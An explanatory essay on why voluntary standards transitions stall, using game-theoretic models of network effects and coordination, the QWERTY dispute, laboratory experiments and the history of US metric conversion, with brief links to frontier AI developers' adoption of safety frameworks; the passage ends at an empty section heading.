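# Why voluntary standards transitions stall, and what that means for AI safety standards

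## Network effects and why a better standard may not be adopted

A standard is a specification or practice that many parties share, such as the distance between two rails, the shape of a plug, the format in which computers exchange messages, or the routine by which a chemical plant checks its valves. A standards transition is a move by many parties from one standard to another. These transitions often stall, with firms, agencies and whole countries still using an old standard decades after most of them have said they want a new one. Since the 1980s, economists have developed a fairly precise account of why this happens.

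Many standards are voluntary, meaning that no law requires anyone to follow them, though customers, insurers or trading partners may still insist on them. A mandate is a legal duty to adopt a standard by a set date, with a penalty for failing to do so. A gatekeeper is a private party, such as a browser maker or an insurer, that can make others adopt a standard without a legal mandate because it controls something they need.

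A network effect usually links the parties' choices, because each user gains when more others use the same or a compatible standard. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, traced this gain to several sources. A telephone is worth more to its owner when more households have one. A computer is worth more when many other people own the same kind, because programmers then write more software for it. A car is worth more when its make is common, because garages stock parts for the makes they see often. Economists call the telephone's gain direct and the computer's indirect, because the computer's gain reaches the buyer through the supply of something else. In all these cases expectations are self-fulfilling, because buyers will pay more for a product they expect to dominate, and so it does.

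The same effect keeps an old standard in use. Its installed base is the equipment, skills and users already committed to it, and anyone who leaves gives up compatibility with all of them. A converter reduces that loss by letting the old and new standards work together. It can be a device or a practice, such as a machine that translates between two kinds of network address or a label in two units. Staying with the old standard can be sensible, since the loss of compatibility is real. Economists use the term "excess inertia" only when the parties stay even though together they would gain by switching.

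These ideas come from work on keyboards and modems, and they apply, with some care, to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A frontier developer's AI safety framework is its published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. One developer's framework does not need to be compatible with anyone else's to work, so a developer hesitating to adopt a strict framework has less reason to worry about compatibility than about what its rivals will do.

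### Two reasons for staying out

A firm that praises a new standard but does not adopt it may be in either of two positions, and a remedy for one can be useless for the other. In a simple game that shows the difference, two firms each decide whether to adopt. If both adopt, each gets 4, in profit or whatever else it cares about, and if neither does, each gets 2. A firm that adopts alone gets 0, because it has paid for the change and has no one to share the standard with. Which position the firms are in depends on what a firm gets by staying out while its rival adopts.

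| Payoff to a firm that... | if its rival adopts | if its rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| adopts | 4 | 0 |
| stays out | 3 (coordination problem) or 5 (social dilemma) | 2 |

In the first case, a firm gets 3 if it stays out while its rival adopts. Each firm then wants to adopt only if the other does, which economists call a coordination problem. Both adopting is stable, and so is neither adopting. If a firm thinks its rival will adopt with probability *p*, adopting is worth 4*p* on average and staying out is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Adopting is therefore better only when *p* is above 2/3. A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to adopt or stay out will stay out, because it expects 2.5 from staying out and 2 from adopting. If its rival reasons the same way, both get 2 when they could have had 4.

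Talking helps somewhat, but a firm that plans to stay out still does better if its rival adopts (3 rather than 2). It therefore has a reason to promise adoption anyway, and its rival knows this. Stronger assurances work better, such as a contract that binds each firm only once the other has signed.

Suppose the payoff for staying out while the rival adopts is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the firm that stays out keeps its costs down and takes its rival's customers. Staying out now pays 5 rather than 4 if the rival adopts, and 2 rather than 0 if it does not. Each firm gains by staying out whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both adopted. This is a social dilemma, and reassuring a firm that its rival will adopt does not solve it, because the expected payoff from staying out, 2 + 3*p*, exceeds the 4*p* from adopting for every possible probability *p* that the rival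 adopts.

Both versions have a network effect, since an adopter does better when its rival also adopts and has more reason to adopt. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) call network effects "strong" only when they outweigh each party's own preferences, so that everyone would rather do what the others do. The problem is one of coordination only when network effects are strong in this sense. They also mention a case that is closer to safety than telephones are. When one producer in an industry of a few large firms holds back its output, the other producers who are holding back gain from the higher price, but each of them then typically has more reason to raise its own output.

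Both kinds of firm say the same things in public, so the useful question is whether a firm that has not adopted the standard would do so if it were certain that its rivals would. For a frontier developer considering slow and costly tests, the answer depends largely on how many customers it could win by releasing a model while a rival was still testing.

Penalties act on both problems. In the social dilemma, suppose a regulator fines each firm that stays out. Staying out now pays 5 minus the fine if the rival adopts and 2 minus the fine if it does not. A fine below 1 does not change either firm's choice. With a fine between 1 and 2, a firm does better to adopt if its rival adopts but still does better to stay out if its rival stays out, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem again. At a fine of 1.5, for instance, a firm adopts if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to adopt,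 so assurances, which were useless before, begin to matter. With a fine above 2, a firm does better to adopt whatever its rival does.

That arithmetic assumes that the fine falls on both firms when both stay out. Bad publicity, by contrast, often falls only on a firm that declines a standard its rivals have adopted, so no firm is shamed if none adopts. Such a penalty can turn the dilemma into a coordination problem if it is larger than 1. But however large it is, it can't make adopting a firm's best choice whatever the other firm does, because neither is penalized when both stay out.

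Converters can help or hinder adoption. In the coordination problem, a converter that raises a lone adopter's payoff from 0 to 1.5 cuts the confidence a firm needs that the other will adopt from 2/3 to 1/3. But the same converter may also let the firm that stayed behind share in benefits the adopter paid for. If it raises that firm's payoff from 3 to above 4, it turns the coordination problem into a social dilemma.

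### Firms that agree and still do not move

Even a few competent firms may not solve a pure coordination problem on their own. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, worked out when they do.

There is no excess inertia when firms decide in turn, all prefer the new standard provided everyone uses it, and have complete information about one another's preferences. The last firm will switch if every other firm has. The second-to-last firm can work this out, so it will switch if those before it have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first can switch safely, knowing the rest will follow.

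The argument is convincing for two firms but much less so for fifty. As Farrell and Klemperer point out, it requires every firm to see all earlier choices and to trust reasoning with about as many steps as there are firms, and experiments have shown that people do not reliably reason that way. If the first firm would lose heavily by being stranded, it should not rely on this reasoning, and the reasoning fails once firms stop relying on it. Size helps because a very large firm's move may change the payoffs enough that the others do best by following, whatever they expect of each other.

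In the second part of their analysis, Farrell and Saloner no longer assume that each firm knows how much the other would gain from the new standard. Each knows its own gain and can only guess the other's. A firm can switch at either of two dates and cannot switch back. Firms then fall into three groups. Those with the most to gain switch at the first date, hoping the other firm will switch too. A second group waits and switches at the second date only if the other firm has already switched. The third group never switches.

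In a numerical example, each of two firms has a type *i*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A firm with a higher type likes the new standard more. The payoffs are as follows:

| Payoff to a firm of type *i* | if the other is on the old standard | if the other is on the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| on the old standard | 0 | −0.1 |
| on the new standard | 2*i* − 1.9 | *i* − 0.4 |

If the other firm has switched, following gives *i* − 0.4 and staying gives −0.1, so a firm follows when its type, *i*, is above 0.3. However, it prefers both firms switching to both staying only when *i* is above 0.4. Firms with types between 0.3 and 0.4 would therefore follow a switch even though they would rather neither firm had switched.

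Leading is riskier, because the other firm will end up on the new standard with probability 0.7 and refuse with probability 0.3. Leading is therefore worth 0.7(*i* − 0.4) + 0.3(2*i* − 1.9), or 1.3*i* − 0.85, which is positive when *i* is above about 0.65. If firms decided this way, two firms that both favoured the switch would fail to move about 18% of the time, because both would have types between 0.4 and 0.65.

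Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that nothing will happen if a firm doesn't lead. The other firm might lead instead, and the firm that waited could then follow without risk. Leading therefore makes a difference only when the other firm would not have led anyway. At the threshold *t* for leading, the other firm is a follower with probability *t* − 0.3 and a refuser with probability 0.3, so *t* solves (*t* − 0.3)(*t* − 0.4) + 0.3(2*t* − 1.9) = 0. This gives a threshold of about 0.72, and the share of agreeing pairs that fail to move rises to about 29%.

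Farrell and Saloner call it symmetric inertia when both firms want the change and each would follow the other, but neither leads. In later work they compared such firms to hungry penguins at the edge of the ice, each hoping that another will dive first and reveal whether there are predators. They compared parties that stay still simply because each expects the others to do so to horses tied together. An agreed signal might be enough to move these parties, because none of them is waiting for another to take a risk first.

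Asymmetric inertia occurs when the firms disagree about switching and stay put, even though one would gain more from a joint switch than the other would lose. Suppose the firms' types are 0.6 and 0.35. If both switched, the first would gain 0.2 and the second would lose 0.05. The second would follow the first despite this loss, but the first doesn't know that, so it doesn't lead, and the pair forgoes a joint gain of 0.15.

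Suppose the firms hold a straw vote before the first date, in which each says whether it favours a joint switch. Neither has a reason to lie in this example, because a firm that dislikes the switch gains nothing by bringing it about, and one that likes it gains nothing by discouraging the other. If both say yes, both switch at once, so symmetric inertia disappears. If the votes differ, the firm that said yes learns that the other's type is below 0.4, and only a quarter of such firms would follow. Leading is then worth 0.25(*i* − 0.4) + 0.75(2*i* − 1.9), which is positive only for types above about 0.87. Without the vote, a firm of type 0.8 would have led and one of type 0.35 would have followed. After the vote, both keep the old standard, at a joint loss of 0.35.

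| Outcome across all pairs of firms | without a vote | with a straw vote |
|---|---|---|
| both switch | 31% | 39% |
| one switches and is stranded | 17% | 8% |
| neither switches | 52% | 54% |

A joint switch would raise the two firms' combined payoff in 68% of pairs. Voting helps, mainly by preventing some firms from mistakenly switching alone, but in more than 40% of the pairs that would gain from a joint switch, the firms still don't make one. The percentages depend on the payoffs chosen. The pattern fits Farrell and Saloner's general point that communication helps firms that agree but can make things worse for firms that don't.

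The opposite failure, which economists call excess momentum, is also possible. If the loss from being left alone on the old standard rises from 0.1 to 0.4, every firm would rather follow than be stranded, so any firm of type above 0.4 can switch first without risk. When a firm of type 0.5 switches, it gains 0.1, but a firm of type 0.1 follows and loses 0.3, leaving the two worse off by 0.2 in total. Farrell and Klemperer describe a common form of this, in which newcomers settle together on a new standard and ignore the loss to an installed base that cannot move. A penalty for staying out has the same effect as a larger loss from being stranded, so a penalty large enough to end all delay will also push through some changes that were not worth making.

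Adoption can stall even when firms have no doubts about each other's preferences. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by the economists Ostrovsky and Schwarz in which each firm picks a date to adopt and the actual dates slip a little at random. In the coordination problem above, with the payoffs counted per day, a firm that delays by a day gains 2 if it would otherwise have gone first (2 with both on the old standard, against 0 alone on the new) and loses 1 if it would have gone second (3 against 4). A firm therefore benefits from delaying unless its chance of going first is below one third. The two firms' chances add up to one, so they cannot both be below a third, and at least one firm always wants to move its date later. With a charge of 1 for each day on the old standard, a firm benefits from delaying only if its chance of going first is above two thirds, so two firms aiming for the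 same day can both keep to it.

### Rival new standards

Parties often agree that the old standard should go but disagree about what should replace it. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) illustrates the problem with two firms that prefer different standards. Each gets *B* if they go separate ways and a larger sum, *C*, if they settle on the same standard, and the firm whose preferred standard wins gets an additional *D*. When *D* is close to zero, the firms will settle the matter in a meeting. As *D* grows, each firm has more reason to hold out for its own design, even though both would do better with either design than with a split. The extra *D* may come from patents in the design, a head start in building it, or an installed base that is compatible with only one of the designs.

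Firms may not want compatibility. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose it, sometimes even when society would gain, because a common standard would give smaller rivals the same advantage. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off.

Standards committees exist to resolve this, but they are slow. Economists model the process as a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to give in. Farrell and Klemperer note that delays can be very long when a standard needs near-unanimous consent, because a party that gives in gains nothing until the others do too. They also cite Simcoe's finding that, at the body that writes internet standards, more patents and more commercial participation were associated with longer delays.

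If no one settles the matter, the market may splinter into several small, incompatible networks, even though all their users would do better on one. Quadraphonic sound, which played music through four channels, failed in the 1970s partly because record companies and equipment makers backed incompatible versions. Inventors had a working idea of the fax in 1843, but by one account that Farrell and Klemperer cite, competing systems held it back for over a century, until a consensus standard arrived in the late 1970s. AM stereo radio spread slowly in the United States because several comparable systems were available. Stations avoided open coordination for fear of antitrust law, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, did not take the lead.

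The clearest case is the 56K modem, a device for reaching the internet over a telephone line, because the rival versions were equally good and the episode was short. *Adoption Delay in a Standards War* (Rysman, 2003) describes how two groups of firms launched incompatible versions at almost the same time in early 1997. A customer whose internet provider had chosen the other version got only the older speed of 33K. Sales disappointed both groups, who blamed the standards war and turned to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It issued a common standard in early 1998, and sales rose sharply immediately afterwards.

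Neither version came to dominate the market, although simple theory would have predicted that one would pull ahead by chance and win. Rysman's explanation is that internet providers had a reason to split between the two, since a provider on the less crowded version faced less price competition. Customers saw no clear leader and waited, and the longer they waited, the less a provider stood to gain by joining the likely winner. The providers' splitting and the customers' waiting therefore reinforced each other. No firm was acting foolishly, and removing either standard would have ended the delay.

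Kretschmer (2007), in *Splintering and Inertia in Network Industries*, extended Farrell and Saloner's game to two new technologies and found that the second one makes firms less willing to lead. A firm keen on change now runs two risks, that nobody will follow and that another firm will adopt the other technology at the same time. With a single new technology, keen firms in this model always lead. With two equally good ones, they lead with probability 1/2 + *q*/*p* (or always, if that comes to one or more), where *p* is the share of keen firms and *q* the share of followers. If 60% are keen and 15% are followers, a keen firm leads three times in four. Firms that would be happy with either technology are the most likely to hesitate, because they have the most to gain by waiting to see which one catches on. Still, having two technologies makes some adoption more likely, and Kretschmer found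 cases in which it leaves the parties better off.

### The typewriter dispute

All this shows that harmful lock-in is possible, but not how often it happens. Economists have argued about that for forty years, mostly over the QWERTY keyboard.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) started the argument with the history of the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacture and finished the QWERTY layout. The United States probably had little more than 5,000 of these machines in 1880. Better mechanisms soon removed the jamming problem, and some successful rivals used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began to offer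 QWERTY as well.

David's explanation has three parts. First, touch typing, introduced in the late 1880s, was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start, so a machine's value came to depend on how many typists knew its layout. Second, each typist who learned QWERTY made it more attractive to employers, and each employer who bought it gave typists more reason to learn it. Third, rearranging a machine's keys cost less than retraining a typist, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David wrote that the result was standardisation "on the wrong system", and he cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard had paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

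The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis looked for those experiments and described what they found in *Typing Errors* (1996), a Reason magazine article openly hostile to the theory of lock-in. The Navy had given 14 typists 83 hours on Dvorak machines, and their speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists retrained on QWERTY gained only 28%. But the Navy's report compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The report also didn't make clear how the Navy had chosen the QWERTY typists. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies during the war, and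 a later investigator reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

This removes the main support for David's claim that QWERTY is much the worse keyboard, but it does less harm to the explanation of how the market settled. Farrell and Klemperer, who present both sides, point out that beginners have nothing to relearn. If QWERTY is only 5% slower and a typist types for a fifth of the working day, Dvorak would be worth 1% of a beginner's earnings. Since beginners still learn QWERTY, the network effect would have to be worth at least that much to them. That is a surprisingly large effect for a product that most people use at their own desks. Whether everyone should switch is a separate question, because trained typists would have to retrain while newcomers would get most of the gain.

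The dispute continues. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still complain that David's article entrenched two misconceptions among many readers. The safest reading is that QWERTY is good evidence that a network effect can hold a standard in place for a century, but not of how much anyone loses as a result.

### What people do in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have a great advantage over the history of typewriters because the experimenter decides which standard is better. The economists Hossain and Morgan had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms, one of which was plainly inferior but sometimes had a head start. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), they report that in sixty runs their subjects "never got stuck on the inferior platform".

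This evidence for the optimists is fragile. *Platform selection in the lab* reports that the original result replicated, but that coordination broke down when the experiment raised the payoffs for some outcomes in which players failed to coordinate. The change did not alter any player's best reply to the others' choices. Results were also worse when the inferior platform was at first the only one available, as the old standard is in most real transitions.

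Group size makes a larger difference still. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments in which students chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the *lowest* effort anyone in the group had chosen, minus 10 cents for every unit of the player's own. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30. If all chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A player who chose 7 when somebody else had chosen 1 earned 10 cents. This is a pure coordination problem. Nobody gains by choosing less effort than the others, and everybody can see which outcome is best.

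Groups of 14 to 16 failed almost completely. Crawford's (1991) *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* recounts that their first choices were widely scattered, and that within ten rounds 72% of the players had reached the lowest effort. Group size matters because, if the only choices are 7 and 1, choosing 7 pays more on average only when the chance that *all* the others choose 7 is above 50%. A player with one partner therefore needs to be just over 50% sure of that person, while a player with fifteen others acting independently needs to be more than 95% sure of each.

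Van Huyck and colleagues then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never do worse than any other choice. In the first round 84% of players chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. When the cost was restored, effort collapsed again, and within five rounds 84% of players were at the lowest level. The rounds of near-perfect cooperation had not given them lasting confidence in each other. Changing the cost had changed whether it was safe to choose 7, not how players understood the game. A large enough penalty for not adopting a standard would similarly make adoption the best choice whatever others do, but adoption may collapse if the penalty is later removed.

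Pairs did far better, especially when the same two people stayed together. In those pairs, 90% of the players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the partners every round, choices showed no clear trend. Two players are easier to coordinate than fifteen, but much of the success came from meeting the same partner again, since a player who chose the highest effort early could hope to bring the other up to it. A few large firms that watch each other for years are in a better position than a large group of strangers, as long as their problem is one of coordination.

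In this game, a single low choice spoils the result for everyone, but few standards are that fragile. In a companion experiment, Van Huyck and colleagues made pay depend on the group's median choice, so that one cautious player could do little harm. In nearly every case, groups of nine settled within ten rounds on whatever median the first round had happened to produce and stayed there, rather than falling to the lowest choice or rising to the highest.

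## The United States and the metric system, 1866 to the present

The United States has been moving towards the metric system for 160 years without completing the change. Congress first relied on persuasion and later placed a legal duty on part of the government, so the American case helps show how much a legal duty adds to a voluntary standard.

Congress made metric measures legal but optional in 1866. The United States signed the international Treaty of the Meter in 1875, and since 1893 its government has defined the pound and the foot in terms of the kilogram and the metre. Even so, people kept using feet and pounds in daily life. According to *Metric Conversion* (1994), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), early supporters began by teaching people the system's advantages, because they assumed that no law would work until the public was ready. From about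 1890 they wanted the government to adopt the system in its own work and the rest of the nation to follow. Congress tried the same two strategies in the same order after 1975.

### The Metric Board

Britain began converting to metric in 1965, which made the question more urgent in Washington. In 1968 Congress ordered a three-year study. Staff at the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, sought facts and opinions from more than 700 groups, according to the U.S. Metric Association, which campaigns for conversion. Their 1971 report, *A Metric America: A Decision Whose Time Has Come*, recommended a planned move to mainly metric use over ten years. *A Capsule History*, a short official account, notes that Congress left out the ten-year period when it finally legislated.

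The *Metric Conversion Act of 1975* declared a policy of coordinating "the increasing use of the metric system", but it set no target date and expressed no preference for metric units over the old ones. It created a 17-member US Metric Board to plan and coordinate voluntary conversion, but gave the board "no compulsory powers". President Gerald Ford stressed in his *Statement on Signing the Metric Conversion Act of 1975* that conversion was to be "completely voluntary".

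The Board could help an industry that had chosen to convert, but it could not advocate conversion. Congress also reserved seats for manufacturers, unions, small businesses, builders, teachers and others, and some of the people who filled them opposed the metric system. GAO later named these as the Board's two basic weaknesses. At a 1979 meeting the members argued over whether encouraging metric use was part of their job under the act. They settled on a statement of their role that uses the word "voluntary" seven times and is reprinted in the U.S. Metric Association's *The United States Metric Board (USMB)*.

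Many people, meanwhile, thought conversion was mandatory. For *Getting a Better Understanding of the Metric System* (1978), GAO surveyed businesses, trade associations, state governments and the public, and found that 42% of small businesses, 30% of building and construction associations and 23% of the public believed this. Fewer than one in five knew what the national policy was. Most of the businesses that replied, and most state governments, also thought conversion was inevitable for them, and GAO judged that this belief had prompted conversions as much as any expected benefit had. These were the self-fulfilling expectations that Katz and Shapiro would describe a few years later, but they rested partly on a misreading of the law, so a firm that was converting because it thought it had to could stop once it learned otherwise.

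GAO found too little evidence "to support or refute" the belief that conversion was inevitable, and it doubted that conversion would be worth the cost. It expected conversion to cost billions of dollars but could not estimate a total. Industry could achieve many of the promised benefits, such as a smaller range of product sizes, without giving up inches and pounds. Among the largest industrial companies, 60% thought a common measurement language would make trade easier, but more than 80% expected no significant change in exports or imports.

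In every group, more respondents supported conversion than saw any advantage in it for themselves. Small businesses thought the disadvantages outweighed the advantages for their own firms, although they viewed the effect on the country more favourably. So conversion was apparently not a coordination problem for many of these firms.

The switch to selling petrol by the litre came closer to a real coordination problem. Many pumps could not handle a price above 99.9 cents a gallon, and the Board calculated that converting them to litres would cost at least $94 million less than altering them to show higher prices. Petrol retailers were generally willing, and the Board voted 13 to 1 to support the change, warning that without a coordinated plan the switch would be haphazard. But the Board had no power to set a date. Drivers can easily compare two stations only if both post prices in the same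 unit, so a station that changed alone risked losing customers. By mid-1981 the change was moving more slowly than expected, and some stations, notably Standard Oil's in California, had gone back to gallons.

In 1981 the Board reported to Congress that it lacked the clear mandate it needed to bring about national conversion. President Ronald Reagan, who wanted to cut spending, closed the Board in the autumn of 1982. Frank Mankiewicz, then president of National Public Radio, later took credit for urging a White House aide to press for the closure. The Board's last report concluded that using two systems confused everyone and that conversion had not cost too much. *Metric Issues for Small Business*, a 1981 study for the Board, had also found that small firms seemed to have converted "with little trauma". These findings come from firms that had chosen to convert, presumably because it suited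 them, so they are a poor guide to what conversion would have cost everyone else.

### A duty on federal agencies

Congress tried again in 1988, when it was worried about American competitiveness abroad. In that year's trade act, it named the metric system the "preferred system of weights and measures" for trade and commerce but left its use voluntary for private firms. It required every federal agency to use metric units in its purchases, grants and other business by the end of fiscal year 1992, as far as was economically feasible. An agency could keep the old units where metric ones were impractical or likely to cause significant inefficiency or a loss of markets for American firms. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that put the Department of Commerce in charge and required each agency to write a transition plan.

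This was weaker than a full mandate. It set a deadline, but agencies that missed it faced no penalty, and each agency decided for itself whether an exception applied.

The agencies made little progress at first. By February 1990, only 6 of the 37 that GAO surveyed for *Metric Conversion* (1990) had finished their guidelines, and only one had a transition plan. In 1989, 27 of them had devoted less than one employee's time to the work. Nine of the ten committees meant to coordinate the agencies had never met. Commerce, the lead agency, had assigned the equivalent of three and a half people, and an official at one small agency wondered why his agency should do anything when Commerce did so little.

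Planning improved quickly after the executive order, and by 1994 more than 30 agencies had produced guidelines, plans or progress reports. Purchasing hardly changed, because agencies bought what the market sold. The government's central buying office gave GAO figures for 15 product lines, including soap, paint, washing machines and paper. Its purchases were less than 1% of industry sales in 10 of those lines and no more than 5.9% in any of them. Its suppliers were mostly small firms with no foreign customers, and it could not offer them enough business to justify new sizes. Other rules also discouraged metric purchases. Agencies had to prefer ordinary commercial products, which were seldom metric, and American-made ones, although foreign suppliers were more likely to sell in metric sizes.

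The installed base of American printing presses made it more expensive to print on A4, the international standard paper size. The government's printing office asked for bids to print two tax publications on A4, in runs of 800,000 and 1.6 million copies. The bids came in more than 30% above the cost of the usual American size, and the office cancelled the job. A4 is slightly longer, and the presses in general use could fit only one A4 page in the space that held two American ones, so the printers would have had to throw away the surplus paper or buy new presses.

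When NASA requested an exemption from the metric rule, it said it should neither lead nor lag behind American industry as a whole. That was sensible for a single buyer, but if every buyer reasons this way, none will switch. The same thing happens in Farrell and Saloner's model when firms are willing to follow others but not to switch first.

GAO found more resistance to changes that affected businesses or the public more directly. The Secretary of Agriculture exempted programmes that dealt with farmers. Of 74 responses to a proposal on metric units in oil and gas production, 72 were opposed. The National Weather Service had calculated in metric units for decades but converted its results to Fahrenheit and inches for broadcasters, because television networks feared losing viewers if they gave forecasts in metric units. If a network could win viewers by keeping Fahrenheit while its rivals switched,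 the networks were in a social dilemma, and a promise that the others would switch too would only have given each network more reason to keep Fahrenheit.

GAO concluded that the government could not succeed by "becoming a metric island in a nonmetric nation".

### The highway deadline

The Federal Highway Administration had real leverage over the states because it gave them about $18 billion a year for roads. In June 1992 it announced that after 30 September 1996 it would pay only for projects designed in metric units, unless it granted an exception. Most states began to comply with this mandate. The Congressional Research Service's *Metric Conversion and the Federal Role* (1997) gives figures from the policy's defenders, including the Department of Transportation. More than 40 states were surveying and designing new projects in metric units, and states had spent nearly $71 million, about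 0.4% of one year's federal highway aid, converting their standard plans, specifications and computer programs. The agency had also granted exceptions for more than a thousand projects.

Unlike highway design, which concerns engineers and contractors, road signs concern every driver, so the agency handled signs separately and never set a deadline for converting them. Newspapers attacked the idea of metric signs in 1992, and from 1993 Congress repeatedly banned spending on them. Senator Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas thought the metric system made sense for global competition. But The Christian Science Monitor's *GAO Report Finds That Metric Conversion in US Is Barely Inching Along* reported her view in 1994 that changing speed limits "for the sake of being consistent with our trading partners seems silly". That June the agency shelved the plan.

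A study for the agency later put the cost of metric signs at between $15.6 million and $826 million. The low figure was for routine replacement, in which states change each sign when they would have replaced it anyway, and the high one was for posting both units. Routine replacement was cheaper, but drivers would have seen miles on some signs and kilometres on others for years.

Congress suspended the design deadline in November 1995, ten months before it would have taken effect. The law barred the Secretary of Transportation from requiring metric plans before 30 September 2000 and from making states spend money on metric signs. By then Congress was turning against federal requirements on states in general. In January 1996, a commission reviewing those requirements for Congress recommended that the metric rule be among those dropped. Opponents of the rule cited contractors' costs and wanted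 to leave the choice to the states, while its defenders warned of confusion and wasted preparation. In 1998 Congress removed the 2000 date.

Some states had already spent money preparing for the change when Congress made it optional, so the states that waited had saved theirs. Withdrawing a deadline may also do harm by giving everyone a reason to doubt the next one.

In 1996, makers of concrete blocks and recessed lights won protection from some federal metric requirements. About 95% of the products used in buildings needed only a "soft" conversion, which relabels a product in metric units without changing its size. This helps explain why construction was the government's main success in metric conversion, with about $12 billion of federal projects using metric units by July 1993. A "hard" conversion changes the product to a round metric size. Concrete blocks and recessed lights have to fit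 the dimensions of the building around them, so some agencies had begun to require hard metric versions, and the manufacturers objected. The Savings in Construction Act of October 1996 stopped agencies from requiring these versions except in limited circumstances, such as when the installed price would be no higher. It also made each agency that awards construction contracts appoint an official to answer complaints about metric requirements.

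### What did convert

Makers of cars, tractors and earth-moving equipment, along with their suppliers, had already converted in the 1970s and 1980s without any general requirement to do so. In *A Metric for Success*, Carver (1994) linked the use of metric units in these industries to global sourcing, since a company that buys parts and builds products in several countries wants a single set of sizes. Carver ran the government's metric programme and was arguing for conversion. GAO had also observed in 1978 that decisions by the "giants" of industry affected their customers and suppliers. A car maker buys enough of a supplier's output to make new sizes worthwhile, which the federal buying office could seldom do.

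Scientists had used metric units for many years before any rule required it. In 1991 two of the largest funders of American research, the National Science Foundation and the Public Health Service, made metric units a condition of their grants. Most researchers had to change little, and the funders controlled the money, so they could easily secure compliance. The cause of the change in medicine is less clear. Hitchcock and Coates (1981) listed health care among the areas of American life that the metric system was entering, and Carver noted that customers readily accepted metric vitamin doses. The most likely explanation is that medicine works closely with laboratory science and adopted its units.

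Wine and spirits went further toward metric than any other consumer goods. Wine producers completed their conversion by January 1979, and spirits producers were to follow a year later. The industries wanted metric bottles for what GAO called "marketing reasons", but federal rules on permitted bottle sizes then required every producer to change from the same date. Because the industries were willing and the deadline was firm, the conversion was complete within a few years.

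GAO found that per-volume prices for most wines and spirits that had converted to metric sizes rose by up to 11% more than prices for those that had not. The increases were largest in the sizes that were hardest to compare. GAO checked prices only in places with some price control, so the effect elsewhere may have differed. A later study for the Metric Board concluded that firmer government guidance would have served the public better.

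Soft drink makers did not need to switch to metric bottles on the same date. One sold well in metric bottles, and others copied it, usually when they were introducing a new container anyway. Brewers and dairies saw no benefit and kept their old sizes. Each firm could decide for itself because bottle size has almost no network effect. A two-litre bottle of cola is no less useful when milk comes in gallons.

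In August 1992 Congress required most other packaged goods to carry both metric and customary units, and let manufacturers choose which to put first. Packaging law had been about to require metric units only. Manufacturers objected that a quart would become an awkward fraction of a litre and look like less for the money, and that switching to round metric sizes might require expensive new machinery.

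A dual label is a converter that lets shoppers use either system and costs the manufacturer little more than ink. It also removes most of the inconvenience that might have pushed people to finish the change. The Weather Service's practice of calculating in one system and publishing in the other has the same effect.

### Whether the voluntary policy was to blame

Supporters of conversion often blame its failure on the decision to make it voluntary. The Board's complaint to Congress in 1981 suggested the same cause, and state officials who met that year called for stronger legislation. The case of petrol pumps supports this view, because willing retailers would clearly have saved money by converting and lacked only a common date. Wine and spirits producers had such a date, and they converted.

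The duty on agencies is harder to fit into this account, since it was not voluntary and it stalled too. It had broad exceptions and no penalty, which made it too weak to count as a real mandate, but a stricter duty would still have fallen on the wrong party. An agency that buys 1% of an industry's soap cannot change the size of the packets, whatever the law requires of it. Congress would have had to require the soap makers to convert, and it never tried to do that for the economy as a whole.

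The highway programme is the closest thing to a test of a stronger duty. The threat of losing federal money prompted most states to start converting within a few years, and the policy failed because Congress withdrew it, not because states failed to comply. A mandate needs political support until its deadline and beyond, and this one imposed visible costs on contractors and states for a benefit that few voters could see.

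Unfamiliarity with the metric system explains little of why the US transition stalled. In 1982 the Board's education member reported that most states either required schools to teach the metric system or included it in their tests, according to Education Week (1983). The article also quoted a prediction that for pupils "metric will be routine". Those pupils are now roughly 50 to 60 years old and still measure driving distances in miles.

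A better explanation is that the parties were in different positions. Exporters and large manufacturers gained from metric units whatever other firms did, and they converted. Petrol retailers needed only an agreed date for switching. But many firms that sold only at home expected to gain nothing even if everyone converted. When Commerce surveyed companies in the early 1990s, some said that their customers were not asking for metric products, and those that did not export saw no need to change. Because such firms do not want the new standard even if everyone else adopts it, they face neither a coordination problem nor a social dilemma, and assurances about what others will do are unlikely to move them.

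### The case for keeping both systems

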